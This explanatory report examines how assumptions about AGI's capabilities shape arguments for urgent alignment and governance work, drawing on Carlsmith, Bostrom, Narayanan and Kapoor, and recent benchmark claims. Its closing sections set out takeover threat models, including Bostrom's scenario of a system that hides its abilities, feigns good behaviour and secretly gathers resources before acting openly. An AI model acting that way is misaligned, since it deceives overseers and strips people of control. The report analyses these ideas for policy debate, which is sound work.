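# How assumptions about AGI's capabilities shape the case for urgent alignment and governance work

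## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. Writers differ on how many tasks and how much skill this requires, but they differ far more on what such a system could go on to do in the world. That second disagreement underlies much of the debate over what governments and companies should do about AI, and how soon. It is easy to see in OpenAI's short statement *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025).

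OpenAI describes two schools of thought. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" that will spread as the printing press and the internet did, so society will have time to adapt and the usual tools of public policy will work. In that case, OpenAI wants governments to promote innovation, protect the privacy of people's conversations with AI and help defend against misuse, while placing little additional regulatory burden on most developers. The second school expects superintelligence to arrive and spread at unprecedented speed. If that happens, OpenAI would still want most of these measures but expects little from ordinary regulation, reasoning that a society unable to adapt in the normal way will also be unable to regulate in the normal way. It would turn to the executive branches of several countries, and to bodies such as the AI safety institutes, to coordinate on bioterrorism and self-improving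 AI.

The two policies differ because they rest on different assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how quickly. When an argument for urgent work depends on such an assumption, this report calls the assumption the argument's *capability premise*. OpenAI sells the technology whose regulation it is discussing, so its preference for light regulation deserves some skepticism, but the policy would depend on the premise whoever made the argument. Under either assumption, OpenAI wants a "resilience ecosystem" for AI, modeled on the software, standards, monitoring and emergency teams that make up cybersecurity. The company also takes the second school seriously enough to say that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", which it admits will need more technical work. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026),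 recalls that research results in mid-2023 had already persuaded him that he would see "machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime.

### What the words mean

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. *Strong AGI* falls between AGI and superintelligence. It learns, adapts, acts on its own and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does so faster and at lower cost.

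*Alignment* is the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned. *Governance* covers the laws, agreements, institutions and company rules that decide who builds and uses AI, how fast, and under what checks. Either can fail even if the other succeeds. If a would-be dictator obtains a perfectly aligned system, it will do what he intends, and only governance could have kept it from him. Even if every state honoured a treaty on AI, engineers would still need a method for aligning systems, though the treaty might give them more time to find one.

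An *AI takeover* is a situation in which AI systems, not humans, decide what happens and humans cannot reverse it. It need not involve an attack by robots. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) collects possible routes to a takeover from the writings of experts. These range from a single system that cooperates until it is strong enough to seize control, to humans gradually handing over economic, political and social functions until they have lost control.

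### The argument in steps

Calls for urgent work on alignment or governance tend to share a skeleton, whatever flesh their authors put on it:

1. AI will reach some level of ability; call it X.
2. X is enough to overpower humans, or to displace them from control.
3. Systems with X may not do what their developers or users intend.
4. The remedy, be it a technical method or an institution, takes time to produce.
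5. So work on the remedy must start now.

Steps 1 and 2 contain the capability premise. Step 1 covers the ability and, implicitly, when it will arrive, while step 2 covers the power that the ability is supposed to bring. X has to mean the same thing in both steps. If X is modest, such as a system that can do most office work, step 1 is easy to believe and step 2 is hard. The reverse is true if X is vastly superhuman. A careless version of the argument takes its date from the weakest sense of AGI and its danger from superintelligence, so it doesn't show that the system arriving on that date is the dangerous one.

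Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines X as AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, political or military strategy, engineering and persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand, with reasonable accuracy, how gaining power over humans would affect those plans. A system could have all three properties and still write bad poetry or be unable to fold a shirt. Carlsmith's X therefore requires less breadth than AGI, but more skill at the tasks that bring power.

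His argument then has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. Companies and states will have powerful reasons to build and deploy them.
3. Making a system of this kind that never seeks power in unintended ways will prove far more difficult than making one that does but still looks attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power and do great harm, on the order of a trillion dollars' worth.
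5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The first and fifth premises carry the assumption about capability. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so that the probability of the whole is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × … × P(6 | 1–5)

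Carlsmith put the probability at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later, and called the estimate highly unstable. The form of the calculation is more useful than the figure. A reader who thinks the fifth premise is half as likely as Carlsmith does, but agrees with him on everything else, would get half his figure.

An argument can also depend on the assumption twice without making this explicit. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the case into capability, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences. The capability claim is that some AI systems will be capable enough to pose an existential risk. The claim about consequences is that their power-seeking will lead to permanent human disempowerment. Evidence that a system is dangerous supports the first claim, but the second needs evidence that the system would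 prevail over humans.

Philosophers have given more attention to motive. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that if AGI arises and is misaligned, a takeover catastrophe is likely, because power over humanity would help an AI system achieve a wide range of goals. According to the paper, anyone who rejects this has to hold that a misaligned AGI would be unlikely to seek excessive power. Perhaps some specialised behaviour would serve its goal better than gathering power in general, or a moderate amount of power would serve it as well as a massive amount. The paper finds such replies too weak to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. But one could also accept that the system would seek power and doubt that it could overcome human institutions, an objection that arguments about its goals cannot settle.

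The steps also show where the experts disagree. In the taxonomy of Amadori and colleagues, adherents of the "extinction doctrine" accept the first three steps. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" accept the first two but expect the operators of a superintelligence to keep it under control, so they worry about which state will build one first. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" reject step 2, because they expect AI to take over many human tasks but deny that it will let anyone, human or machine, prevail over everyone else. The first two camps want very different things from governments, even though they share a capability premise that by itself determines how much is at stake.

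### Where the argument comes from

Alan Turing had outlined the argument by 1951, when he wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this passage near the start of its timeline of the subject.

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" came from the British mathematician Irving John Good in 1965 (History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This process would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first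 ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens by declaring that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good assumed the machine would be enormously capable and concluded that building it was urgent. His proviso that it be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control states the alignment problem, but he did not think this a reason to wait. He also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, and he was wrong about the date.

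Good explained how ability might produce more ability but said much less about how ability becomes power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for that second step in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that humans owe their dominant position to their brains. Gorillas are stronger, but their fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way. Humans do move first, since they build the machine and set its initial conditions, and Bostrom asks how they might use that advantage to make an intelligence explosion survivable. The gorilla comparison is only suggestive. Carlsmith, who shares the worry, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

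### Importance and urgency

If the first three steps are sound, alignment and governance are *important*, meaning that much depends on them, but not necessarily *urgent*. Work is urgent to the extent that something is lost by doing it later instead of now, and plenty of important work can wait. Carlsmith says that his main arguments do not require the dangerous systems to arrive within any particular period, and he leaves aside which interventions are available and how they compare with work on other problems. Someone could therefore accept all six of his premises without knowing what anyone should do this year.

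In *Superintelligence 29*, an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace summarises his argument in the last chapter that a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been. Having answers earlier may be worth a great deal for AI safety, but it is worth little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which later people or machines will probably be better equipped to answer. Bostrom therefore advises working on time-sensitive problems before timeless ones, even profound ones.

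Grace pairs this with a reply from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but he saw no way to work on them productively now. He thus grants that the problem might become important but denies that it is urgent. Part of his evidence is now out of date. He pointed to translation programs that had been trained on nearly every parallel English and Chinese text and still translated far worse than people, but by late 2025 OpenAI claimed that AI systems could beat the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions. A commenter on *Superintelligence 29* also spotted a fault in the analogy. We would easily notice if Mars were overcrowded, but we might not notice when technical safety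 work becomes feasible, and that point might come too late for the work to help.

Ng's general point that one can work on a problem too early is still a good one, and people far more worried than he was have made it too. Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, called this problem nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, and the more likely it is that today's research addresses the wrong risk, or the right risk in the wrong way. Ord also gave several reasons to start early. A change of course has more effect the earlier it comes. Skills, money and recruits accumulate over time. And some research has what he called serial depth, meaning that it has many stages and each must be finished before the next can begin, so adding more people at the end does not make up for a late start.

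Ord's conclusion depended on when human-level AI would arrive. In a survey of 174 experts, the median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most eminent subgroup, which left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk. With that much time, he thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work that improved the field's direction or made it grow might be worth ten times as much. If human-level AI is three years away, the advice reverses, because the threat is close enough to see and a movement doesn't have decades for its growth to compound.

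### Slack

Much of the argument concerns *slack*, which is the time until a given capability arrives minus the time the needed work takes. In an example with invented numbers, a reliable alignment method needs 5 years of research, and an enforceable treaty needs 8 years for negotiation, ratification and setting up inspections.

| Years until the capability arrives | Slack for the alignment method (needs 5 years) | Slack for the treaty (needs 8 years) |
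|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 3 | −2 years | −5 years |

If the capability is 10 years away, the researchers could lose four years and still finish the alignment method in time, but the diplomats would finish the treaty too late if they lost three years. The treaty is therefore more urgent, even for someone who thinks the alignment method is more important.

If the capability is three years away, the alignment method and the treaty will both be late, even if work on them starts today. Only work that postpones the capability or makes a remedy available sooner can help. A two-year postponement would be just enough for the alignment method, but the treaty would need five. Postponement usually takes an agreement of its own, and if that agreement also needs eight years, it will come too late to postpone anything. Diplomats might instead settle for a cruder treaty that they could conclude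 in three years.

Urgency is greatest when slack is close to zero, because a year's delay can then decide whether a remedy is finished in time. It does not always rise as the date comes nearer, because once a remedy cannot arrive in time, a further year's delay matters little and the effort does more good elsewhere. The subtraction exaggerates the importance of the deadline, since it assumes that a remedy has no value unless it is complete and on time. An incomplete alignment method may prevent some accidents, and a treaty between two states may restrain the two that matter most.

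Slack also has to be measured separately for each capability and its remedy, because different remedies address different capabilities. Suppose the treaty is meant to stop AI from helping terrorists make pathogens, an ability that arrives in year 3, and the alignment method is meant to prevent a takeover by systems that arrive in year 10. The treaty still takes eight years, so it is now five years late, while the alignment method still takes five and has five years to spare.

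## What different writers assume AGI could do

The term AGI covers several capabilities, and a system can be strong in some and weak in others. It might write software better than almost anyone and still not retain what it learned the day before. Two people can therefore agree that AGI will arrive in 2030 but disagree completely about what it will be able to do. The capability premise has seven dimensions, and writers assume different levels of each.

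### The seven dials

*Breadth* is the range of tasks a system can do, and *skill* is how well it does them compared with people. A chess program has enormous skill but almost no breadth. Phrases like "human-level" are vague about skill, because they could refer to the median adult, the median professional or the best person alive, whose abilities are very different. A system with the skill of a median chemist could take over a lot of routine chemistry work, but we shouldn't expect it to discover what no chemist has.

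*Autonomy* is the ability to act on long plans without help. Small gains in reliability can increase autonomy greatly. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and the system cannot recover from a failed step. The whole plan then succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. A system that notices and fixes its own mistakes will do better than these figures.

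*Learning on the job* means retaining and using what one picks up while working. It can turn a new employee who is useless in the first week into one who is indispensable after a year. A model that can neither keep notes nor update itself can't improve in this way.

*Speed* is how fast a system works compared with a person, and *copies* is how many instances of it can run at once. A developer that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas an employer can't copy a capable person. Finally, *physical access* is what the system can move, build or measure through robots and laboratory equipment, or through people it pays or persuades.

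Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds organised so well that together they far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, so it can solve problems that no number of ordinary minds would solve, however long they worked. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually build the other two, but urgency depends on what a system can do soon.

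The forms are not interchangeable in the short run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research project consists of 20 problems, each of which takes an expert a month and must be solved before anyone can pose the next. If the problems can't be split up, a thousand expert-level copies working at human speed still need 20 months, while a single copy working ten times as fast needs two. If each problem also ends with a two-week laboratory experiment, the fast copy needs a little over 11 months, and a copy a hundred times as fast as a human still needs about nine and a half. More speed would then save almost no time, and only better physical access, or the skill to manage with fewer experiments, would help much.

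### Four definitions

In *Levels of AGI*, published in 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated systems by breadth and skill. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, an "exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a superhuman one outperforms everyone. The paper rated the ChatGPT of its day as "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person. It put autonomy on a separate scale because people choose how much independence to give a capable system. The ratings are now out of date, but Google DeepMind later used the scale's 99th-percentile level as the target of its safety planning.

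*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten abilities taken from a widely used theory of human cognition: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. A high total can hide that failure, since a system with full marks for everything else would score 90 but be of little use in many jobs.

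Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and used "powerful AI" instead in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The system he imagines is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work alone for hours, days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition of strong AGI in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is nearly as demanding.

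| Dial | *Levels of AGI* ("competent") | *A Definition of AGI* | Amodei's "country of geniuses" | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Ten cognitive abilities | Most relevant fields | Virtually everything humans can do |
| Skill | Median skilled adult | Well-educated adult | Above a Nobel laureate | At least equal to top humans |
| Autonomy | On a separate scale | Not scored | Hours, days or weeks | At least equal to top humans |
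| Learning on the job | Must be able to learn new skills | Scored through long-term memory | Not specified | At least equal to top humans |
| Speed | Not specified | Scored against human pace | 10 to 100 times human | Faster than humans |
| Copies | Not specified | Not specified | Millions | Not specified, but they coordinate |
| Physical access | Left out | Not scored | Through equipment a computer can control | Not specified |

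The gaps in the table cause as much confusion as the entries, because readers fill them with their own assumptions. In a year, one copy of a competent AGI working at human speed does a year of ordinary professional work, while a million of Amodei's geniuses working ten times as fast do ten million years of brilliant work. Newspapers might well call both AGI, though it is hard to see how the single copy could threaten a government and much easier to imagine how the million geniuses might.

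### The charge of equivocation

In a 2021 paper in the journal *Ratio*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon conclude that the standard argument for existential risk from AI is invalid because its two premises use different notions of intelligence. The first premise, as they reconstruct it, is that AI may reach superintelligence, at which point humans lose control. The second is the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so even a brilliant system might have no goal except making more paperclips.

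The premise about superintelligence relies on the same idea as Bostrom's gorilla comparison, that general intelligence brings control. But human general intelligence includes the ability to question whether a goal is worth having. The orthogonality thesis is most plausible for what Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence, the narrower skill of finding means to an end that somebody else has set. They think the argument still fails if both premises use the same notion of intelligence. If that notion is general intelligence, orthogonality looks doubtful, since a system able to examine its goals might drop the foolish ones. If it is instrumental intelligence, nothing shows that the system would become superintelligent and escape control. They accept that a badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage, but they don't attribute this to superintelligence.

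Olle Häggström replied the same year that the standard argument survives, because an instrumental reasoner does not have to be narrow. To predict what people will do, it had better understand their moral beliefs, and it may become excellent at moral philosophy in the process. It could understand an argument against its goal without being moved by it, just as a swindler can explain why fraud is wrong. A system considering a change of goal will also presumably judge the change by its current goal. If that goal is to make paperclips, it can foresee that adopting a different one would lead to fewer of them. Skill at means-ends reasoning, if broad enough, would then supply all the intelligence that either premise needs.

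The reply seems right about validity, but it leaves open whether a mind that broad would keep its goals. People sometimes give up an ambition after thinking about it, and some philosophers believe that nobody can fully grasp a moral reason without being at least somewhat motivated by it. Even if that is true, it would be a weak basis for public policy, because a system that revises its goals may not revise them in our favour. Authors can also avoid the dispute by leaving the word out and naming specific abilities instead, as Carlsmith largely does. In terms of the dials, the argument for danger depends on breadth, skill and autonomy, but not on wisdom. The charge does apply to any author who assumes wisdom when predicting superintelligence and drops that assumption when discussing goals.

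### One quantity or many

Assumptions about what AGI could do reflect in part an older dispute about whether different abilities are connected. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) describe two camps in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, though they stress that many researchers stand somewhere between them. *Intelligence realists* believe that a single universal capacity underlies intelligent behaviour, that science can discover it, and that animals, people and machines can be ranked by how close they come to it. *Intelligence pluralists* believe that there are many capacities, each tied to a body and an environment, and that no common scale can rank them.

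The realist picture has a well-known formula, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(μ, π)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment, V is how well the agent achieves goals in that environment, and w is the environment's weight. The sum Υ, over all environments, is the agent's intelligence. The philosophical dispute is mainly about the weights, because they can change which agent counts as more intelligent. Suppose there are only two environments, mathematics and household repair. Agent A scores 0.9 in mathematics and 0.1 in repair, while agent B scores 0.3 and 0.8. If mathematics gets a weight of 0.7 and repair 0.3, A wins by 0.66 to 0.45. If we swap the weights, B wins by 0.65 to 0.34. A realist believes that some weighting is correct, or at least that sensible weightings will mostly agree. A pluralist believes that any choice of weights only reflects what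 somebody happened to care about, including the choice to give each of ten abilities 10 points.

Pluralists often use animals as examples. A desert ant finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled, a method that would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. Realists answer that ants and humans have found different solutions to the same abstract problem of planning a path. Pluralists reply that this shared problem exists only in the analyst's description. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the pluralist position: if every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest asking about other properties instead, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, which may be more useful for safety policy.

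When larger models improve smoothly at many tasks, realists see convergence on general intelligence, while pluralists see systems getting better at tests that humans designed around human abilities. In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft called GPT-4 an early and incomplete AGI. Two years earlier, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had warned against treating every narrow success as a first step towards general intelligence. She quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's joke that this was like claiming a monkey that climbs a tree is making progress towards the moon.

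Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that machines are gaining, so they expect machines to eventually surpass us at everything. They worry about superintelligence and look for alignment methods that will work at any level of ability. They tend to favour international safety standards and rules triggered by a model's general capability, such as licences for the most capable models. Pluralists expect many smaller and more varied dangers, including biased decisions in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation, and would regulate each use separately. The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. Oldenburg and colleagues cite it as an example of pluralism because it sorts risks by where a system is used, but it also puts duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, however their customers use them.

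Pluralism gives a reason to doubt that skill at mathematics will bring skill at strategy, and so a reason to track each ability separately. But it offers only limited reassurance, because a system can be dangerous without being "more intelligent than humans" on any single scale. Being very good at breaking into computers, deceiving people and carrying out long plans is enough, and developers are deliberately working on at least the first and last of these.

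### Whether AGI has arrived

In September 2026 the dispute spread beyond philosophers to the AI industry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived" and that another 400,000 Nvidia processors were about to come online. *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (ASCII.jp, 2026) quotes Brockman's reply that the AGI era was beginning whether one dated it to "this model, the last one, or the next one".

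If three successive models might each have crossed the AGI threshold, the threshold is poorly defined. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Brockman had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that it had become a marketing term. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, since Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra. He had also announced AGI earlier in the year, based on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling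 GPUs*.

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", which mainly emphasizes breadth and learning. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's test, a benchmark of small turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it. Humans can solve every game. Before the launch, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed for each level.

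ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, one for each *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write down. It scored 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. On the Standard harness, the score depended heavily on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and fell to 17.5 per cent at the "low" setting. With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7 per cent. So remembering its own reasoning helped Astra far more than being allowed to reason for longer.

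The adapter allows a fairer comparison with the human testers, who remember their previous moves, while the Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. A similar gap appeared with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 per cent officially and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI ran it with retained reasoning. François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness.

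Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels when it used the adapter and its highest reasoning setting. This surprised the foundation, which had expected humans to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals while the real world is open-ended. It had already said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

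Compared one capability at a time, these positions conflict less than the headlines did. The ARC result is strong evidence about learning within one short game, but it tells us little about whether Astra would retain a new skill after six months in a job. OpenAI's own Charter sets a different test, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides that definition into breadth and autonomy. Astra has plenty of breadth, and its autonomy has improved. It scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, and OpenAI says it takes about 40 minutes per task, against 75 for its predecessor. But it scored only 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating workflows with many steps. None of these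 scores compares Astra with people doing whole jobs, so they cannot show that it outperforms humans at most valuable work, and the last two give little reason to think it does. Astra's physical access is also limited, since it can lay out a circuit board on a screen but someone else has to make it. Neither Brockman nor Huang based his claim on the number of copies, which is central to Amodei's picture.

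By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The list omits the harness, but its 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 matches the adapter run, not the Standard one. Yet the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found that GPT-6.2 had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways. That is one user's impression, but ARC Prize's own figures also show uneven abilities. A smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5 per cent on the first ARC benchmark, 81.7 on the second and 2.55 on the third. A pluralist would expect such unevenness, but a realist can answer that the most capable models now do well on all three.

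One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post by Ethan Mollick, sets the easier test of matching "most human experts at most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". Mollick admits that this leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. He judged that Fable 5.2 "almost" met it, because in many tasks it still fell well behind humans at some important point. On 22 November Elon Musk went further than Brockman had and announced that superintelligence was here, two days after an Anthropic researcher said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk was talking about skill in mathematics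 and LeCun about physical access and the speed of learning, so both could be right, although proving one theorem can't establish superiority in nearly every cognitive domain.

Some tests of AGI concern abilities that hardly matter for safety. The Hornet, a business newsletter, separates four thresholds: reasoning, acting in the world, having an inner self, and behaving morally and socially. It considers the first met and the second a long way off, sees only mimicry of the third, and finds no sign of the fourth. Whether a machine has an inner self matters a great deal for how we should treat it, but much less for whether it could take control, since a system could presumably carry out a plan against us without feeling anything. The Hornet argues that AI is not yet an existential risk because no model has enough influence over the real world. This argument concerns the second threshold, and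 it makes a claim about autonomy and physical access that one can check.

OpenAI's rating of Astra as "critical" for cybersecurity may have been the most important fact about its release for the question of urgency. As Fried explains, the rating means that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Anyone who runs a hospital network or a power grid therefore has reason to repair its software now, whether or not Astra is AGI. The AGI label can also falsely reassure people. Someone who takes Brockman at his word, and notices that humans are still in charge, may conclude that AGI was never dangerous and that alignment can wait, even though a much stronger kind of AGI may still be on its way.

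## From cognitive ability to power over human institutions

Whether the ability to break into well-protected computers gives a system power depends on what those computers control, who notices the break-in and what they can do about it. The argument for urgency needs to explain how ability leads to power, because its second step says that AI at some level of ability could overpower humans or displace them from control.

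The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known advocates of the view that AI is a normal technology, think much of the fear of superintelligence comes from confusing capability with power. Capability is what a system can do, and power is how far it can change the world. A system can become much more capable without gaining power, because people decide what it is allowed to act on. A company can, for example, limit a brilliant program to writing drafts for a human to approve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most control even when AI is far more advanced, and a growing share of ordinary jobs to consist of supervising it.

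The distinction between ability and power is sound, so a test score alone doesn't establish that a system is dangerous. But the distinction doesn't show that power has to be granted. Persuasion, theft, making money and breaking into computers are all ways to acquire power, and a system good enough at them might take power that nobody had granted it. People may also grant it a lot, since a program that can sign contracts earns its owner more than one that can only make suggestions. The dispute is about how much ability a system would need to gain a given amount of power when the people who hold that power don't want to give it up. Some writers think a mind much better than ours could do it, and others think that minds no better than ours could too, if there were enough of them.

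### A better mind

Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead large enough for one actor, human or AI, to overpower all others. This is a demanding standard. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not conquer the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own bomb. Bostrom argues that an AI system would be more likely than a government to use such an advantage. A government has to keep the support of its generals, voters and allies, it doubts its own chances, and it usually has some scruples. A single system with a single goal may have none of these constraints.

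In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could produce such a lead: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Improving its own intelligence matters most, because a system that excels at AI research can use that skill to acquire the other five. His takeover scenario has four stages:

1. Researchers build a system that still depends on them for its improvement.
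2. The system becomes better at AI research than they are, takes over the work and improves rapidly.
3. It makes a long-term plan and prepares in secret. It behaves well, hides how able it has become, and gathers money, computing power and human helpers.
4. Once it is strong enough to win openly, it stops hiding.

The system turns its ability into power in stage 3, which is also when people have their best chance of stopping it. It is already dangerous, but it still runs on machines that others own, so it has to stay hidden until people can no longer stop it. If stage 2 takes years instead of weeks, hiding becomes much harder, because people will have caught weaker systems trying the same thing and rival developers will have systems nearly as good.

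Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a sufficiently capable mind would have little trouble with stage 3. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he claims that such a mind could use any "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" to acquire overpowering capabilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. An internet connection would be more than enough. People will do physical work for anyone who pays or persuades them, often without knowing what the work is for, and a mind that understood the natural sciences far better than we do might need only a little of this help before it could make its own tools.

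When asked for details of how an AI would take over, Yudkowsky often uses a chess analogy. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be sure of losing but can't say which move will beat him. If he could, he would be about as good as the grandmaster. By the same reasoning, any takeover plan a human can think of sets only a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so finding a flaw in the plan does little to show that a superintelligence couldn't take over.

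The chess analogy is fair about prediction but misleading about resources. Chess players start with equal armies, and a player who has lost enough pieces can't win by skill, because a bare king can't checkmate. A new AI system starts with no money, territory or legal standing, and chess doesn't show how large a handicap superior thought can overcome. The argument also gives us no way to discover that it is wrong, since failing to find a workable plan would never count against it. It is a reason to take the possibility of disaster seriously, but a poor basis for Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

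Some of the handicap comes from *chaos*, the tendency of small errors to grow until a forecast is worthless. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely then keeps the forecast useful for only about 20 more days, because ten doublings multiply the error by roughly 1,000. Measuring them a million times more precisely adds only about 40 days. If wars, markets and elections behave at all like this, even a mind vastly better than ours couldn't see very far ahead. But it might not have to. Competent generals win despite weather they can't forecast, because they react faster than the enemy and choose plans that work in any weather. So chaos makes a flawless long-range plot implausible, but it is much less of an obstacle to an opponent who adapts well.

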